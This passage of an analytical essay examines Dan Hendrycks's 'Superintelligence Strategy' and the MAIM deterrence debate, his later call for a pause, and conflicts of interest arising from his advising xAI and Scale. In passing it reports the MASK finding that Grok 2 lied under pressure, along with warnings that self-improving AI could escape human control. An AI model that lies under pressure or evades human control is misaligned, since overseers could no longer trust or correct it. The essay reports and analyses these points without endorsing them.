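A country can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. He also quotes the commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

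Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race and that agreeing on steps of escalation would reduce it. States could begin with minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. However, this depends on the minor steps continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but warns that better-protected projects might leave missile strikes as the only credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states agree not to harden their projects, but the country with the most to hide would gain the most by cheating.

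The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney list conditions that made MAD work, including an unmistakable red line, clear attribution, and weapons that would survive a first strike and almost certainly reach their targets. They find that these conditions are either missing or in doubt for AI sabotage.

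Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison was only a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM depends on stopping a project early, not on retaliation, so it doesn't need forces that can survive an attack or even proof of who carried out the sabotage. This argument answers several items on the list, but in making it they concede the difference that worries Mazarr most. Striking first was pointless under MAD because the victim could still hit back, but MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Calling MAIM pre-emptive does not resolve his objection, which is the hardest to answer.

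### Is MAIM really the default?

Mowshowitz argues that MAIM can deter only if governments take superintelligence seriously, believe their rivals do too, and expect an attack that would either succeed or lead to total war. Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, saw little sign of this. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. This suggests that the paper's word "default" was too strong in 2025, but it does not refute the paper, which predicts sabotage only when a rival seems close to dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

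Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later tried to put a number on the claim, taking the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought China 60% likely to carry out sabotage that delayed American development by at least six months, and America 60% likely to back down rather than risk a world war. The product is

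0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

or about one in four. These are one researcher's judgements, and the outcome he estimates is a delay of six months or more, which need not be a lasting balance. Still, a 25% chance of something this dangerous would justify planning for it, even though it is far from a default.

Two of the RAND critics have since developed alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while keeping up in AI development and protecting their infrastructure and societies against AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down. Both proposals would make sabotage harder, but MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to it. Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence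 arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains a decisive lead. If an intelligence recursion can produce such a lead within months, the two countries' promises of restraint would be much harder to sustain, and the case for MAIM would be stronger.

### Where Hendrycks and Wang stand now

Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause at the DealBook Summit, which directly contradicts the paper's rejection of a moratorium. "Superintelligence Strategy" lists "Pause AI" in its appendix as a more restrictive option that it does not recommend. Constantin reports that Hendrycks blamed the companies for blocking narrower rules and also pointed to the US midterm elections. He said the elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI and had made it possible to discuss a pause openly in Washington.

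These reasons suggest that a pause has become more necessary and more popular in the United States, but they do not address the paper's objection that rival states would keep going and nobody could check. A pause by the United States alone would also conflict with the paper's advice to stay competitive. A joint pause with China would fit the paper better, because inspections and the threat of sabotage could help enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued in 2025 that rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating, and that deterrence could provide one.

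The pause leaves most of the paper's other recommendations intact. Chip controls would still be useful, and Hendrycks wants companies to use part of the pause to help patch critical infrastructure. The slow, supervised recursion that he and his co-authors hoped for would be delayed and might never happen.

Wang, by then head of Meta's AI research, issued his own warning on 22 November. He was reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis is a famous problem about prime numbers, and other mathematicians had yet to read the proof. According to Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026), Wang wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".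 After an outcry, he added that this path was not inevitable and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by months.

Wang's statement contradicts much less of the paper than Hendrycks's does. It repeats the paper's warning about an intelligence recursion, and the word "unconstrained" allows for a supervised one. Lichtenberg does not report that Wang asked for a pause. But if Wang is right about what models will soon be able to do, they are close to the red line that Hendrycks proposed. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja described work on the inspections needed to enforce that line as promising but early.

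## Did advising several AI companies compromise Hendrycks's independence?

Hendrycks took no equity in xAI or Scale, so he could not profit if they grew. But he had other sources of conflict: joint projects with Scale, working relationships that public criticism could damage, and possibly confidential knowledge of competing companies. The joint papers and his public statements do not show that he changed a finding to suit a company he advised. However, the Nature article on HLE did not declare his advisory roles, and in 2025 he defended xAI's safety testing when outsiders could not check it.

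A conflict of interest can exist without bias, so it is much easier to tell whether Hendrycks had conflicts than whether they influenced him.

### Gray Swan and SB 1047

Hendrycks had a clear financial conflict in 2024, when he held a stake in Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded that makes tools for finding risks in AI models. CAIS's lobbying arm had helped to draft the California bill SB 1047, which would have required the companies it covered to use auditing tools. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024. By 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication about technology and politics, had reported that Hendrycks might have a significant conflict of interest because Gray Swan's products seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill called for.

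Gray Swan replied that it was not a compliance auditor, would never become one, and had a business model that did not depend on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that September, as Goldman notes, so how much business it would have brought Gray Swan is unknown.

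This denial does not rule out a conflict of interest, because a company that sells safety testing can gain from a law that makes developers test more, even if another firm conducts the audit. The critics were right about the conflict, whatever their motives, and Hendrycks was right to divest, though he did so only after they complained.

Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, is much more generous to Hendrycks on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He writes that "trolls" tried to present the shares as a conflict of interest, and that Hendrycks has a reputation for being incorruptible because he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity. He seems to mean the Gray Swan stake, and if so, the figure is very uncertain because the company had barely launched. But even a tenth of that would be a lot of money for someone who runs a nonprofit, so giving up the shares is good evidence that Hendrycks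 cared more about the bill.

### What token pay leaves in place

A 0.1% stake in Scale would have been worth $14 million when Hendrycks's role became public, and $29 million seven months later at the price Meta paid. Such a stake would have given an adviser a strong reason to avoid saying anything that might put off a buyer, a reason Hendrycks did not have.

Hendrycks's dependence on Scale as a research partner probably influenced him more than any fee did. Scale supplied most of the staff for HLE, CAIS's best-known benchmark, and worked with CAIS on several other studies. If he had quarrelled with Scale in public, CAIS could have lost that help. The collaboration began before he became an adviser, so giving up the title would not have made him independent of Scale.

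Advisers also have a reason to raise their objections privately, because a company can stop listening to an adviser who criticises it in the press. Private objections may well be the best way to change the company's mind, but the public cannot tell whether an adviser argued hard or said nothing.

Confidential knowledge is a problem mainly because Hendrycks advised several companies. Scale prepares training data for competing developers, and a developer's orders can show which abilities it is trying to improve. If Hendrycks learned about such orders at Scale, he would have had to keep them out of his conversations at xAI. He could have done this by staying out of certain discussions, but neither he nor the companies are known to have published rules for it.

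Hendrycks was open about advising companies. He gave Goldman a statement about his pay at Scale, and an April 2025 conference biography from Singapore introduces him as xAI's safety adviser. The disclosure was weaker where scientists would usually look for it.

### The declaration in Nature

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Nature article on HLE, states that its authors have no competing interests. This appears to conflict with the journal's policy, which also covers non-financial interests and gives an unpaid advisory position at a company as an example. Hendrycks held such a position at xAI the whole time Nature was considering the article, from May to November 2025, and probably at Scale for at least part of that time. The article's author list gives only CAIS as his affiliation.

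Omitting the Scale role matters little because Scale is one of the two organisations on the byline, so readers can see that Hendrycks worked closely with it. Omitting the xAI role matters more because Humanity's Last Exam compares AI models and xAI sells them. The article's main results table includes no xAI model, but the public test was bound to rank xAI's models against its competitors'.

Other authors also had interests to declare. More than seventy worked at Scale, a supplier to AI developers. Wang had been running Meta's AI research for about five months when Nature accepted the article, yet the article lists him only under Scale. Authors normally give the affiliation they had when they did the work, and the Scale employees may have thought that naming their employer was enough disclosure. Even so, "no competing interests" poorly describes a benchmark that an AI supplier helped build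 and an adviser to an AI developer helped lead.

This is a failure of disclosure, but it is not evidence that anyone distorted the results. Outside reviewers have been able to check the public questions.

### Who gained from the joint work?

Scale had the most to gain commercially from HLE. It sold data to developers whose models the test ranked, including OpenAI, and they could use a hard test to find out what data they still needed. Scale also used HLE to promote itself, calling it "a groundbreaking new AI benchmark" when it announced the first results. Working with a nonprofit safety organisation made that claim more credible than if Scale had built the test alone.

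xAI benefited too. In July 2025 it announced that its new model, Grok 4, had scored 44.4% on HLE, the highest result so far, as a contributor to the test recounts in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam*. The score belonged to Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model together, and it could use tools such as web search. It is therefore not comparable with the 21.6% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored without tools in the Nature article. Without tools, Grok 4 scored about 25%, which was still slightly better than Gemini but much less impressive in an advertisement.

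Hendrycks was advising xAI when it made this announcement, but xAI did not need his help to aim for a high score, since anyone could download the public questions. The private questions are more sensitive because they would lose their value if a developer saw them. Anyone who helps run the test and also advises a developer should keep the two jobs strictly apart, even if nobody suspects a leak.

The filter the organisers used to choose questions could also have helped the companies Hendrycks advised. It relied on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but none from xAI or Meta, so it lowered only those three companies' scores. An innocent explanation is that the filtering models were among the strongest available in late 2024. The advantage was also small, since DeepSeek R1, another model outside the filter, scored about the same as OpenAI's o1. It should have shrunk further as the companies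 released new models.

Scale's published ranking does not seem to favour companies connected to it either. In May 2026 a Google model ranked first, almost six points ahead of Muse Spark, which came from Wang's division at Meta, although Meta owned 49% of Scale. CAIS also published some research that reflected badly on xAI, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted to protect the company. In the MASK study, which CAIS and Scale published in March 2025 while Hendrycks was advising Scale and xAI, xAI's Grok 2 was among the models that lied most often under pressure.

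"Superintelligence Strategy" is harder to judge because it contains recommendations rather than measurements. Its support for American competitiveness suited Scale as a military supplier, and its rejection of a moratorium suited every company that trains large models. But it also called for chips that report their location, legal duties for AI agents, and data centres that stay vulnerable to sabotage, none of which AI companies would have asked for.

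While advising xAI, Hendrycks also supported SB 1047, a bill with binding rules that would probably have applied to the company. Musk's public support for the bill makes this weaker evidence of independence, because Hendrycks could support it without opposing Musk.

### xAI's unpublished safety tests

The launch of Grok 4 put his two roles in more direct conflict. Leading developers usually published a report on safety tests with each new model, but xAI released Grok 4 without one. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, said xAI's handling of safety was completely irresponsible. Both men worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing.

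Hendrycks replied on X that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He was in a good position to know, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. But his reply did not answer the main complaint, because outsiders still had no results to examine and could not tell which dangers xAI had tested for or how well the model had done. xAI published a short report in August, more than a month after the launch.

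This episode shows both the benefit and the drawback of having an adviser inside a company. Without Hendrycks, the public would have known even less about the tests. But people were likely to believe him partly because he ran an independent safety organisation, and he was speaking up for a company he advised. The head of such an organisation would normally be among those demanding the results. Hendrycks may have demanded them in private, and may even have helped bring about the August report, but no public evidence confirms or rules out either possibility.

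### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026 CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which criticizes Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, an issue of the CAIS newsletter.

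*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three more specific charges that CAIS made against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. The second is that in February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, by dropping its promises to pause even if competitors did not. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

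The statement went up on the day that Hendrycks reportedly announced he had stopped advising AI companies. Anthropic competes with both xAI and Meta.

The list of signatories makes the statement difficult to dismiss as a competitor's campaign. Signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder whom Hendrycks had first emailed about safety in 2023, was an early signatory, but he had since left xAI to run another company, River AI.

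The text also says that Anthropic's "rivals" are racing to build superintelligence. It singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a fair reason for a statement about hypocrisy to focus on Anthropic, but it does not show that the company is more dangerous than xAI or Meta, and a reader who saw only the headline could easily think it is. A separate comparison of all three companies on the same standards would have been more useful to anyone worried about the risks.

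The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was not entirely clear about its own part in the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), opens by saying that CAIS "joined" a coalition in signing it. Six days later, its newsletter said that CAIS had led the effort, and both contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. The website describes Hendrycks only as the organisation's executive director, although several other signatories list past positions, including Babuschkin at xAI and Gretchen Krueger at OpenAI. Listing him as a former adviser to xAI would have let readers judge for themselves.

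### Was it worth advising them?

Hendrycks justified advising xAI by saying the company would be powerful with or without him. He told TIME that he raised the danger of competition when he first met Musk, who agreed that xAI shouldn't aim to come first in an "extinction race". An outside critic would probably never have had that conversation. An adviser can also learn what a company actually tests and where its engineers struggle, which makes his public work better informed.

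The weakness of this argument is that almost nobody can check it. There is no public example of xAI or Scale changing a decision because of Hendrycks, and Musk's agreement did not stop xAI from trying to build leading models. This doesn't mean that he failed, because companies rarely announce that an adviser has talked them out of something dangerous. But they have the same reason to keep quiet when they ignore his advice.

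The MisAnthropic Statement contains a good argument against advising, though it concerns a company's image and not its advisers. If a reputation for safety helps a company attract investors and staff, then a respected safety researcher who advises it for $1 a year gives it something valuable, whether or not it listens to him. Hendrycks could reply that he never called xAI safe, and that he stood by his warning about competition after he joined. Still, his defence of the Grok 4 tests helped xAI when it needed credibility.

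Advising one AI company is much easier to defend than advising several. If Hendrycks had advised only xAI, where his role was publicly known, readers could have taken that connection into account whenever he spoke about AI companies. Each additional role gave him another source of information, but also another company whose secrets he had to protect and whose goodwill he might want to keep. Meta's purchase of almost half of Scale made these obligations even harder to keep separate.

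Hendrycks could have reduced most of these problems without resigning. CAIS could have kept a public list of his roles, with their dates and any limits on what he could say, and he could have declared them in every paper that compared AI models. He could also have left comments on xAI's safety tests to colleagues with no role there. These steps would have cost him far less than giving up his Gray Swan shares did.
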